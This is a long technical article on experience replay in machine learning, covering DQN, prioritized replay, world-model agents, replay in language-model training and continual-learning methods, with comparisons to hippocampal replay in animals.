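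1. **Act.** The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring.
2. **Store.** It saves the transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s*′), meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state, in a replay buffer. The buffer holds the latest million transitions, and each new one pushes out the oldest.
3. **Sample.** After every four new transitions, it draws 32 from the buffer at random, all equally likely.
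4. **Update.** For each of the 32 it computes a target, *r* + γ max *Q̂*(*s*′, *a*′), and changes the network's weights to bring *Q*(*s*, *a*) closer to it.

The factor γ, here 0.99, discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. *Q̂* is the target network, a copy of the main network that the agent refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not change with every update. If a transition brings no reward and the best next action is worth 5, the target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If the current estimate is 4, the temporal-difference error (TD error) is 0.95.

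The buffer lets the agent reuse data, which matters most for rare events. The agent draws 32 transitions for every four it stores, so each one is used in eight updates on average. The buffer also breaks up correlated samples. Thirty-two consecutive transitions cover about two seconds of play and look nearly alike, so training on them would push the shared weights hard in one direction. A random sample from the whole buffer draws from about 18 hours of play, including stretches when the agent behaved differently.

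Old transitions remain usable because the training target depends on the network's current estimate of the best action in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. Learning methods without this property, including most of those used for language models, have much more trouble with old data.

### An engineer's idea with a biological label

The name "experience replay" comes from Lin (1992), *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin's simulated agents collected food and dodged enemies on a 25-by-25 grid. Lin argued that using each experience once and then discarding it was wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to acquire. Replaying experiences also spreads the credit for a reward more quickly to the actions that led to it. The paper does not mention the hippocampus,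 sleep or the reactivation of memories in brains.

Lin also recommended replaying sequences backwards, 14 years before Foster and Wilson published their recordings of reverse replay in rats. Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and then finds a reward. On a first forward pass, only C's value rises, because the values of A and B depend on later states whose values are still zero. A backward pass updates C, then B, then A, so all three rise in one pass. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) tested the idea on the Atari game Breakout and found more stable results than with random sampling. This is weak evidence for the backward order, since it comes from one game and from a run that was, according to the paper, too short for ordinary replay with so small a buffer.

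Mnih and colleagues, by contrast, called replay "biologically inspired". They cited Lin, the 1995 paper on complementary learning systems, and a review of reactivation in the brain. They suggested that the hippocampus may carry out a similar process during rest, updating estimates of value through the basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in choosing actions. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist on the team, says in an R&D World article that complementary learning systems theory inspired parts of DQN.

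Neuroscience may well have encouraged the team to choose replay, but the procedure they used was already more than 20 years old. Roscow, Chua and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Learning offline*, a review of both fields, that computer scientists and neurophysiologists discovered replay independently.

### Removing the buffer from DQN

Mnih and colleagues trained versions of DQN with and without replay, and with and without the target network, for 10 million frames each. They tried three learning rates and reported the highest average score that each version reached. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the results:

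| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |

With the target network in place, adding replay raised the Breakout score from 10 to 317. On Seaquest, the target network alone scored higher than replay alone, and the two together scored far higher than either. The table shows that DQN needs its buffer, but removing the buffer stops both data reuse and shuffling, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

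DQN's performance fluctuates even with a replay buffer. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that an agent averaging over 400 points on Breakout may average only about 200 after another long stretch of training, and attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by saving the best version of the network, which works for a benchmark but is little help to an agent that must keep learning while in use.

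*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that a larger replay buffer substantially improved some algorithms but made little difference to others, including DQN. The agents that benefited used multi-step learning, in which the learning target is the sum of the rewards from several steps plus an estimate of the rewards that follow.

### How far the buffer resembles the hippocampus

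The clearest difference is the order of events. Hippocampal replay retraces a path in sequence, forwards or backwards, while DQN deliberately breaks up the sequence by drawing single transitions at random.

The brain may also mix memories less than DQN does. Roscow and colleagues note that most decodable replays just after a trial repeat that trial, whereas DQN mixes each new transition with thousands of others. They count between 0.4 and 2 replays per trial for familiar, poorly rewarded episodes, and as many as nine when the reward was very surprising. They point out that DQN draws 32 samples at a time, but the comparison is rough because a rat's trial lasts much longer than a single transition. More interleaving may happen during sleep, but experimenters usually record only one task and would miss replays of anything else.

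DQN replays stored experience after every fourth transition, while it is playing. DeepMind (2017), the company that built DQN, nevertheless compared the buffer to sleep and described the agent as reviewing its data "offline".

DQN's replay buffer does only part of the job that complementary learning systems theory gives to the hippocampus. In the theory, an animal can use a new memory immediately, before the neocortex has learned from it, but DQN doesn't use its buffer when choosing an action. *A Complementary Learning Systems approach to Temporal Difference Learning* describes an agent that is closer to the theory because it calculates an action's value from both a deep network and a small, fast-learning memory. The agent had several advantages over DQN on a grid world, on balancing a pole and on driving a car up a hill. These tasks are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show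 whether following the theory more closely would help a large agent.

### Choosing what to replay

Uniform sampling gives a dull transition the same chance as an informative one. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favoured transitions with large TD errors, where the network's prediction was furthest off. The probability of drawing transition *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σₖ *p*ₖ^α

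where the priority *p*ᵢ is the absolute error plus a small constant, so that no transition's chance falls to zero. The exponent α sets how strongly the errors count. Take a buffer of three transitions with errors of 4, 1 and 1, and ignore the small constant. With α = 1, the probabilities are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. With α = 0.6, the value that Schaul and colleagues settled on for this version of the method, they are about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. With α = 0, sampling is uniform.

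Uneven sampling distorts what the network learns, because surprising events now seem more common than they are. To correct for this, the agent multiplies each update by an importance weight,

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* · *P*(*i*)))^β

where *N* is the number of stored transitions. With α = β = 1, the first transition in the example gets a weight of 1 / (3 × 2/3) = 0.5 and the others get 1 / (3 × 1/6) = 2. The agent then divides all the weights by the largest, which leaves 0.25, 1 and 1. It therefore draws the surprising transition four times as often as either of the others, but takes steps a quarter of the size. On average the correction restores the balance of uniform sampling. The agent still benefits, because many small steps, each computed afresh, follow a curved error surface better than one large step does. In practice β starts at 0.4 or 0.5, a partial correction, and rises to 1 by the end of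 training.

Prioritizing transitions by their error can go wrong in two main ways. First, the agent recomputes an error only when it replays the transition, so most priorities in a large buffer are out of date. A transition whose error was small when it was stored may be deleted before the agent returns to it, even if it would now be useful. Second, if rewards are partly random, some errors never shrink, so the agent keeps replaying transitions that have nothing left to teach it.

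On 49 Atari games, one version of prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level and improved 41 of the games. The gain was smaller for a tuned version of Double DQN, a stronger agent that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Prioritising by the size of an error raised that agent's median from 111% to 128%, while prioritising by the error's rank raised it to just 113%. Both versions made learning about twice as fast.

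Schaul and colleagues cite evidence that rodents replay rewarded and surprising experiences more often. Their method also closely resembles prioritised sweeping, a planning technique that computer scientists published in 1993. They tried borrowing more directly from rats by favouring outcomes that were better than expected over those equally far below expectation, but the preliminary results were inconclusive.

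### Rainbow's ablation

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined prioritised replay with five other improvements to DQN in an agent called Rainbow. It reached a median of 223% of the human score on 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN. When they removed one component at a time, performance dropped most without prioritised replay or multi-step learning. The full agent beat each of these two reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games.

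This is a cleaner test than the one on DQN because the agent without prioritisation still had a buffer, trained on as many samples as the other agents, and had a running time within 20% of theirs. The result supports choosing samples by error, but it does not show whether an agent needs a buffer. In the same test, multi-step learning, which nobody claims came from studying the hippocampus, mattered about as much as prioritisation.

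Prioritised replay does not help every agent. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) modified Rainbow to estimate rewards over several time spans at once. On four of ten randomly chosen games, prioritised replay made the modified agent worse, although Hessel and colleagues had found it helpful on three of those four. The agent set each priority by averaging its errors over all the time spans, which may have been a poor guide to what it still had to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that Rainbow's components interact differently on smaller benchmarks. It is therefore worth repeating the ablation when adding prioritised replay to a new agent.

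### Gain and need

A large error does not always make a memory worth replaying. In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018), Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that the brain ranks memories by how much replaying each one would increase future reward. This is the reinforcement-learning account of replay to which Zhou and colleagues object. The value of replaying a memory of state *s* is the product of two terms:

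value of replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to *s* because the replay changed its choice there. Need is the number of times it expects to visit *s* in future, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a rat at a junction values going left at 4 and going right at 0, so it goes left. If a replay raises the value of going right to 10, the rat will switch, and the gain is 10 − 4 = 6. With a need of 0.5, the replay is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the replay instead raises the value of going left from 4 to 8, the rat still goes left, so the gain is zero. Prioritised replay would rank this second memory highly because its error is large, but Mattar and Daw's rule would give it a priority of zero.

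The rule explains why replay changes direction. When a rat has just found food, gain is highest for the steps immediately before the food, then for the steps before those, so replay runs backwards. When the rat is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. In simulations of simple mazes, the rule reproduced both patterns.

The exact rule is impractical for an agent with a million stored transitions, because the agent would have to perform each update to find out how much it helped. Yuan and Mattar, in *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021), tested an approximation that replaced gain with the usual TD error and multiplied it by a learned estimate of need. It outperformed ordinary prioritised replay in a maze and a selection of Atari games. The experiment gives some support to including need, but it did not test gain, which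 is the part of the rule that differs most from prioritised replay.

### Agents that keep no buffer

A3C, an early alternative to DQN, learned without a replay buffer, although many researchers regarded replay as essential for combining deep networks with reinforcement learning for some years after DQN. It ran many copies of the game in parallel, and because the copies were at different points in the game, their combined data were varied. In a comparison compiled by Hessel and colleagues, with games starting from positions that human players had reached, A3C's median score was 116% of the human score, compared with 68% for DQN, 110% for Double DQN and 128% for Double DQN with prioritised replay. The small differences mean little because the agents did not all train in the same way, but A3C was clearly competitive with the agents that used replay.

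A3C also used a different learning rule. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), removed the buffer from Q-learning. Their agent, PQN, has no target network either. It collects data from many parallel copies of the environment and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range. They prove that this kind of normalisation can keep the updates stable. PQN was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN.

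An animal has only one body, so it can't learn from parallel copies of itself. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) is more relevant to the brain analogy because its agents each learn in a single environment. They learn from each transition once, as it arrives, and then discard it. They normalise their inputs and rewards, and limit any update that would overshoot its target. They also keep eligibility traces, which are fading records of which weights contributed to recent estimates, so that a surprising reward can adjust the values of earlier actions without replay. On simulated robots and Atari games, they matched or came close to the performance of agents that train on batches from a buffer.

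DQN's collapse without replay therefore reflects a weakness in its particular design. It does not show that every deep network needs replay to learn from reward, and it is weak evidence that brains do. Brains might still use replay to learn more from scarce experience or to protect old memories. The buffer-free agents mostly learned one game or one movement task at a time, so their success is little evidence of how well they would keep earlier skills.

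Whether to use a replay buffer depends mainly on how hard it is to collect new experience. A buffer is very useful when each trial wears out a robot, since the same trial can be used eight times. It may add memory use and complexity for little benefit when a simulator can easily run many copies.

### Learning from imagined experience

An agent can also train on simulated experience. In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, in which the agent learns a model of its environment while acting in it. The model predicts the next state and reward for any state and action, so the agent can try out actions in the model and update its estimates as if the results were real. Unlike a buffer, a model can predict outcomes for actions the agent never took, much as rats replay paths they have never travelled.

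Lin compared replaying stored experience with using a model of the environment. Replay worked better than a model the agent had to learn, because the model was wrong early in training and misled the agent. When Lin supplied a perfect model, neither approach was consistently better. Lin also pointed out that a store of past experiences is itself a kind of model that needs no training and reproduces the environment's real outcomes in roughly their real proportions.

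Later work showed both the promise of learned models and the danger Lin had noticed. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the game *Doom*, entirely inside a neural network's simulation of it. When the simulation had little randomness, the agent found ways to stop the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for 2,086 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, no better than acting at random. Adding randomness made the simulation's flaws harder to exploit, and the agent then survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

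The Dreamer agents developed this approach. The third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), works in three stages that it repeats throughout training:

1. It acts in the real environment and stores the results in a replay buffer.
2. It trains its model on sequences from the buffer.
3. Starting from states in those sequences, it imagines 15 steps ahead and uses the imagined rewards to improve its choice of actions.

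DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience imagined by that model. With one fixed set of settings, it performed well on more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. It still needs a replay buffer, because the model of the environment has to learn from stored data.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained without interacting with the real environment. It learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised only inside that model. It obtained diamonds in the real game, though in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

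Researchers often call this kind of training "dreaming", but its success does not depend on any similarity to sleep. Dreamer alternates between acting and imagining throughout training, rather than imagining only in a separate sleep-like phase. Its results are good evidence that learning from a model can work, but they don't test whether brains learn that way during sleep.

### Replay when training language models

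Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem. A program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes much of the computing time, which is a reason to store and reuse them.

Old answers cause more trouble here than old transitions do in DQN. The usual methods assume that the current model wrote the answers, so they must apply a correction when another model wrote them. The exact correction multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. That ratio is the product of the ratios for every token, the word fragments in which the model writes. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a single answer would far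 outweigh all the others. Practical methods correct token by token and cap the ratios, which keeps updates stable but introduces some bias.

*RLEP* (2025) reports a gain from replaying correct answers. Its method first collects answers that a checker has confirmed as correct, then trains the model on a mixture of these and newly generated answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 19.8% to 22.3% on the 2025 AIME, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on the easier AMC. Training with replay also reached the baseline's best accuracy in fewer updates. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to about half a problem. Comparing the number of updates also leaves out the computation needed to collect the correct answers.

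*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Schaul and colleagues' formula to account for how recent each experience is, which could help with out-of-date priorities.

Other studies measure how much training suffers when the data is stale. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch and colleagues let a model write new answers while it was still training on slightly older ones. Performance fell as the answers became older, but it fell less with some learning methods and with larger models. Using answers only slightly out of date, they trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster with no loss of quality.

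*Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) went much further, using answers at least 256 updates old. Without the cap on the ratios, training on this data went well at first and then broke down. A gentler limit, which restrains only the most extreme ratios, kept training stable and matched the accuracy of training on fresh answers. A short trial of a replay buffer can therefore succeed even when longer training would fail, so a trial should run for as long as the final model will need to train.

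## Replaying stored examples when tasks arrive one after another

A classifier that learns one group of classes after another can also use a replay buffer. DQN's buffer held the latest million transitions, but a continual learner often has room for only a few hundred labelled examples, which must represent everything it learned earlier.

It is doubtful that the brain inspired the first uses of replay in machine learning, although *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as brain-inspired. The earliest uses the paper cites date from 1989 and 1990, and the first evidence it cites of replay in rats dates from 1989 and 1994, so the two lines of work started at nearly the same time.

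### Choosing what to store

The most common rule for choosing which examples to keep is reservoir sampling. The first *m* examples fill a buffer with *m* places. When the *n*th example arrives after that, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to *n*. If the number is *m* or less, the new example replaces the one in that place. Otherwise, the program discards the new example.

Every example seen so far then has the same chance, *m*/*n*, of being in the buffer. Just before the *n*th example arrives, each earlier one is in the buffer with probability *m*/(*n* − 1). If it is there, it stays when the new one arrives with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the product is *m*/*n*. The method works without information about how long the stream will be or where one task ends and the next begins.

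Reservoir sampling stores classes in proportion to how often they appear in the stream, so a rare class gets few places in the buffer. In a very small buffer, even common classes can be missing. With 85 equally common classes and 85 places, the chance that a given class has no stored example is (1 − 1/85)⁸⁵, or about 37%, so the network would have nothing to replay for about 31 classes. With three places per class the chance falls to about 5%, and with 13 it is negligible.

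Class-balanced rules prevent this by reserving an equal share of the memory for each class. One version, the ring buffer, keeps the latest few examples of each class. Others keep the examples whose internal features are closest to the class average, or to several cluster centres within the class.

### Mixing old and new

Replay also requires choosing how much of each training batch to take from the buffer. One common choice is half, and another is to pool the buffer with the new task's data and sample from the pool, as *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) does. The expected share of old examples is then the size of the buffer divided by the size of the pool. With 200 stored images and 10,000 new ones, that is about 2%, or on average less than one image in a batch of 32.

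A third option sets the balance in the error measure itself. *TypiCore* (2026) gives the formula as

*L* = λ · *L*(buffer) + (1 − λ) · *L*(new)

where λ is the weight on the replayed examples. Raising λ protects old knowledge and slows new learning.

These choices determine how often the network trains on each stored example. If the buffer holds 200 examples and the network replays 10 of them at each of 1,000 steps, it performs 10,000 replays, or about 50 per example. The number per example can be much higher in benchmarks. If a network makes 50 passes over 10,000 new images, in batches of 32 new and 32 stored images, it performs 500,000 replays. It trains on each new image 50 times. If the buffer's contents stay the same, it trains on each of the 200 stored images about 2,500 times. With pooled sampling, it would use old and new images equally often, but the old ones would have little influence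 on training.

### Memorising the buffer

Repeating the stored examples so many times can cause overfitting, where the network learns to recognise those examples without keeping what they have in common with the rest of their class. The error on the buffer drops almost to zero, while accuracy on other examples of the same classes stops improving or falls. The replay error alone doesn't show this, so it helps to set aside some old examples for testing and never replay them. *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data* (2021) notes that a network that overfits a tiny buffer may also underfit the new tasks.

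Lopez-Paz and Ranzato thought it obvious that training directly on a small memory would overfit, which is one reason they used stored examples only to check and alter each training step. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019). Their network learned to classify handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy, then learned the same digits rotated. The buffer held ten images from the first task, one per digit.

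When the network trained on those ten images alone, it memorised them and its accuracy on the first task fell to 40%. When it trained on the ten images and the new task together, it still memorised them, but at every angle its accuracy on the first task was higher than with the new task alone. The new data limit how much the network overfits to the stored examples, but this stops working when the tasks conflict. For large rotations, where an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, training on both gave 30% accuracy on the first task, worse than training on the ten images alone.

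### How much a tiny buffer can do

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried larger benchmarks, with one pass through the data. These are average accuracies on 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, by number of images stored per class. A-GEM is a version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method that needs less computation.

| Method | 1 image | 3 images | 5 images | 13 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 54.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
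| Replay, ring buffer | 56.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 53.1% | 59.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

Sequential training with no remedy for forgetting scored 40.6%, so one stored image per class raised accuracy by about 15 points. Replay also added little training time. Training took 116 seconds with a ring buffer, compared with 87 without replay and 230 with A-GEM.

The ring buffer did better with one image per class, and reservoir sampling did better with five or more. The same was true on two other image collections. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that uses reservoir sampling until some class has only one example left, then gives each class an equal share of the buffer. Reservoir sampling probably does better in larger buffers because their contents keep changing, so the network repeats each image less often.

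These scores are higher than they would be in class-incremental learning, because the network received the task label and had to choose among only five classes. The joint-training score of 68.3% is also a poor upper limit, because replay can exceed joint training. On bird photographs, replay with ten images per class reached 76.5%, compared with 65.6% for joint training. Replay gives a network extra training on old examples, which may help after a single pass through the data for reasons that have little to do with forgetting.

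### Storing the network's old answers

A label holds little information. It identifies a picture as a cat but not as a cat that looks rather like a dog. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store more. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), saves each example *x* with the list of scores *z* that the network gave to the possible classes at the time. Later training minimises

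*L*(new) + α · ‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖²

where *h*(*x*) is the network's current list of scores and the second term is an average over replayed examples. The network must therefore keep giving similar scores, and not just the same top answer. A second version, DER++, adds the ordinary error on stored labels, in case the saved scores were poor. The name comes from "dark knowledge", a machine-learning term for the information in a network's full set of scores, and the method owes nothing in particular to neuroscience.

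These are class-incremental accuracies on CIFAR-10, with two new classes per task and 50 passes over each task:

| Method | 200 images | 500 images | 5,120 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% |
| Replay with a buffer chosen for variety (GSS) | 39.1% | 49.7% | 67.3% |
| iCaRL | 49.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| DER | 61.9% | 70.5% | 83.8% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% |

Sequential training scored 19.6% and joint training 92.2%. DER improves on plain replay by 17 points and uses almost the same memory, since the saved scores add only ten numbers to the 3,072 in each CIFAR-10 image. Its running time was also comparable. DER++ draws a second batch from the buffer at every step, so it needs somewhat more computation.

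The benefit shrinks to about one percentage point with 5,120 stored images. It also nearly disappears when the network receives task labels. In that setting, with 200 images, DER++ scored 91.9% and plain replay scored 91.2%. Saved scores mainly help a network that has few stored examples tell apart classes from different tasks.

### Where simple replay stands now

Plain replay was hard to beat under the equal computing budgets described earlier. Recent small-scale tests also show how much its score depends on buffer size. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, increasing the buffer from 8 to 80 images raised plain replay's score from 76.0% to 88.2%. A buffer of 80 is large, though, given that each class had only 100 training images.

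*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) offers an explanation for this dependence. A network can forget because its inner layers stop representing what distinguishes the old classes, or because its final layer, the "head", no longer maps those features to the right classes. A modest buffer can protect the features, but the head needs a larger one because a few examples give a poor estimate of where each class lies in feature space.

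If features are the easier part to protect, leaving them unchanged may be simpler. A network pretrained on a large photograph collection can turn each image into a list of features while its weights stay frozen. A classifier can then store the average features of each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Adding a class doesn't change the old averages, so replay isn't needed to restore them, although the classifier may still confuse similar classes. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) makes this kind of criticism.

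The frozen approach depends on the quality of its pretrained features. According to *DRDN* (2026), methods that steer a pretrained network with small learned inputs, called prompts, work well with pretraining but degrade significantly without it. Replay is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the new data are unlike anything in the pretraining data and the network has to learn new features. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the pretrained layers frozen, trains a small adapter and classifier on top, and replays features based on a stored prototype of each class. Its comparisons include a version without replay. Any claim that replay helps a pretrained network needs this comparison, since the frozen layers might account for most of the result.

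### A fast copy and a slow copy

A buffer and a network already resemble the two systems of CLS theory, since the buffer stores single examples and the network learns gradually from their replay. *Learning Fast, Learning Slow* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2022) introduced CLS-ER, a method meant to match the theory more closely. It adds two copies of the network, a "plastic" one that changes fairly quickly and a "stable" one that changes slowly.

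Neither copy learns from data directly. Each is a running average of the weights of the working network, the one that trains. After a training step, each copy has a certain chance of an update, in which its weights move slightly towards the working network's:

θ(copy) ← α · θ(copy) + (1 − α) · θ(working)

This is the running average described earlier, applied to weights instead of experiences. With α = 0.999 and an update at every step, the average reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps. If updates happen at only a tenth of the steps, it reflects about the last 10,000, so the stable copy retains more of what the network knew during earlier tasks.

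The copies influence training through the buffer. For each replayed example, the program asks which copy gives the higher probability to the correct class and takes that copy's scores, *Z*, as a target. The working network then minimises

*L*(new and replayed labels) + λ · (mean squared difference between its scores and *Z*)

DER uses saved scores for the same purpose, but they go out of date. Arani and colleagues point out that scores saved during the first task cannot reflect how its classes differ from 80 classes that arrive later. The averaged copies produce fresh scores every time. After training, the stable copy makes the predictions.

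Arani and colleagues tested a version with only one copy, called Mean-ER, to find out what the second copy contributes. These are class-incremental accuracies for three buffer sizes. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes arrived in ten groups of 20.

| Dataset and buffer | Plain replay | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 images | 44.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 57.7% | 70.4% | 75.2% |
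| CIFAR-10, 5,120 images | 82.5% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 images | 8.5% | 17.7% | 23.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 500 images | 10.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5,120 images | 27.4% | 45.7% | 46.7% |

With 200 stored CIFAR-10 images, CLS-ER gained 21.4 points over plain replay. One copy of the model with averaged weights accounts for 17.1 of these points, and a second accounts for 4.3. Across the table, the first copy provides between 55% and 95% of the gain, so weight averaging has the larger effect. The second copy also helps, most clearly with small buffers.

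Arani and colleagues took weight averaging from Mean Teacher, a 2017 method for learning from partly labelled data, rather than from research on the hippocampus. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) uses a method called Weight Space Consolidation, which also keeps a running average of the weights, and justifies the averaging on the grounds that it finds flatter, more stable solutions.

In the CIFAR-10 test with 200 images, the working network inside CLS-ER scored 50.1%, about five points above plain replay, while its stable copy scored 66.2%. So most of the improvement comes from predicting with averaged weights, and much less from the copies' effect on the working network's training. A useful control would be plain replay with an averaged copy that makes the predictions but doesn't affect training.

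The stable copy's slowness also makes it worse than the working network on new classes. With 500 stored images, the working network finished with 97.8% on the newest pair of classes and 51.1% on the oldest, while the stable copy finished with 78.6% and 77.5%. The stable copy was further behind after the fourth pair, when it scored 46.1% on the newest classes and the working network scored 98.3%. A user of CLS-ER may therefore have to wait for the stable copy to catch up. The "fast" copy also lags behind the working network and is fast only compared with the stable copy.

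### What the extra copies cost

All the comparisons in the table hold the number of stored images constant, but CLS-ER's two copies of the network also take memory. The network in these tests, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes at ordinary precision, so two copies need about 90 megabytes. That is enough for some 29,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, more than half the training set. Plain replay scored 82.5% with 5,120 images, which take up only 16 megabytes, while CLS-ER scored 75.2% with 500 images and its two copies. If memory is the limit, storing more images works better in this test. CLS-ER makes more sense when privacy rules limit how many images anyone may keep.

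DER++ is a stricter comparison for CLS-ER than plain replay is, because it needs no copies of the network. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, DER++ scored 64.9%, only 1.3 points below CLS-ER and above the version of CLS-ER with one copy. On Tiny ImageNet, CLS-ER led by much more, 23.5% to 11.0%. Part of that gap may come from the training schedule. Arani and colleagues made 50 passes over each Tiny ImageNet task, whereas the DER++ and plain replay results come from Buzzega and colleagues, who made 100 and so repeated the same 200 images more often. CLS-ER also has five settings to tune.

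Later methods have kept the averaging but changed other parts of the design. *TriRE* (2023) combines a single averaged copy with two other kinds of protection against forgetting, and it beat Mean-ER on three datasets. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) uses a fast and a slow copy to predict how vehicles will move.

### Two learners with different jobs

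The idea of learning at two speeds is older than CLS theory. The review *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) describes a 1987 network by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in which every connection had two weights, a slow-changing one for lasting knowledge and a fast-changing one for temporary knowledge.

*DualNet* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2021) gives the two learners different tasks as well as different speeds. The slow learner is a large network that learns general visual features without labels. It makes two altered versions of each image from the buffer, for example by cropping it differently, and trains to produce matching features for both. A second term in its objective discourages different features from carrying the same information.

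Its weights φ also move cautiously. The program first takes several ordinary training steps from φ to reach trial weights φ′, then moves only part of the way:

φ ← φ + β(φ′ − φ)

The fast learner is a small network that takes the same image as input and produces a multiplier for each value in the slow learner's feature maps. In simplified form, the adapted features are *h* × *m*/‖*m*‖², where *h* are the slow features and *m* is the fast learner's output. A classifier uses these adapted features, and its error on each labelled example updates both networks, while the label-free training continues in the background.

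This division between a slow and a fast learner fits CLS theory better than two averages of one network do, because the slow learner builds general knowledge from replayed memories. The fast learner is a poorer match for the hippocampus, because it adjusts features while the buffer stores the episodes.

Pham and colleagues report that DualNet beat earlier methods by a large margin on two image benchmarks. They also compared several objectives for the slow learner, which helps show which kind of label-free training works best but not whether two networks are necessary. A fair control would be one network with the same total size, buffer, label-free objective and number of training steps. Without this control, we can't rule out that the gain comes from extra training on unlabelled images, which engineers use widely with no appeal to the brain. An extended version, *Continual Learning, Fast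 and Slow* (2022), presents the design as a general framework for continual learning.

### What engineers left out

Hayes and colleagues compared replay in brains with replay in neural networks and listed features of replay in brains that engineers had mostly ignored. Researchers have since tested several of these features, with mixed results.

**Compressed memories.** The brain doesn't replay raw images. It reactivates highly processed versions of them, so a network might store features from a middle layer instead of pixels. *Lifelong Compositional Feature Replays Beat Image Replays in Stream* reports that one stored feature map reduced forgetting more than a whole image did, with 3.6% of the memory. Of all the omissions, this one has the clearest payoff. The designer still has to choose the layer. Features from an early layer take more space, while features from a late layer can train only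 the few layers after it. (This is a different kind of compression from the speeding-up of replay in rats, which has no obvious counterpart when a network trains on still images.)

**Selective replay.** Brains replay only some experiences. Hayes and colleagues cite one theory that brains favour old memories that overlap with new ones, because new learning is most likely to disrupt those. The replay method described earlier that favours the examples most at risk follows the same logic. It clearly beat random replay in the GDumb tests but only barely in *DLER*. GSS, which chooses a varied buffer, scored between 6 and 15 points below random storage in tests by Buzzega and colleagues. It also processed only 0.73 examples a second, compared with 3.71 for DER++. Random sampling therefore remains the sensible default for both storing and replaying examples.

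Replay in the hippocampus follows a sequence. Shuffling separate photographs loses nothing because they have no natural order, but video frames do. *Online Continual Learning on Sequences* (2020) describes a network with an episodic and a semantic memory that learns which activity patterns usually follow one another and replays them in that order. This shows that ordered replay can work, but testing whether the order itself helps would require a comparison with the same patterns replayed in shuffled order for the same number of steps.

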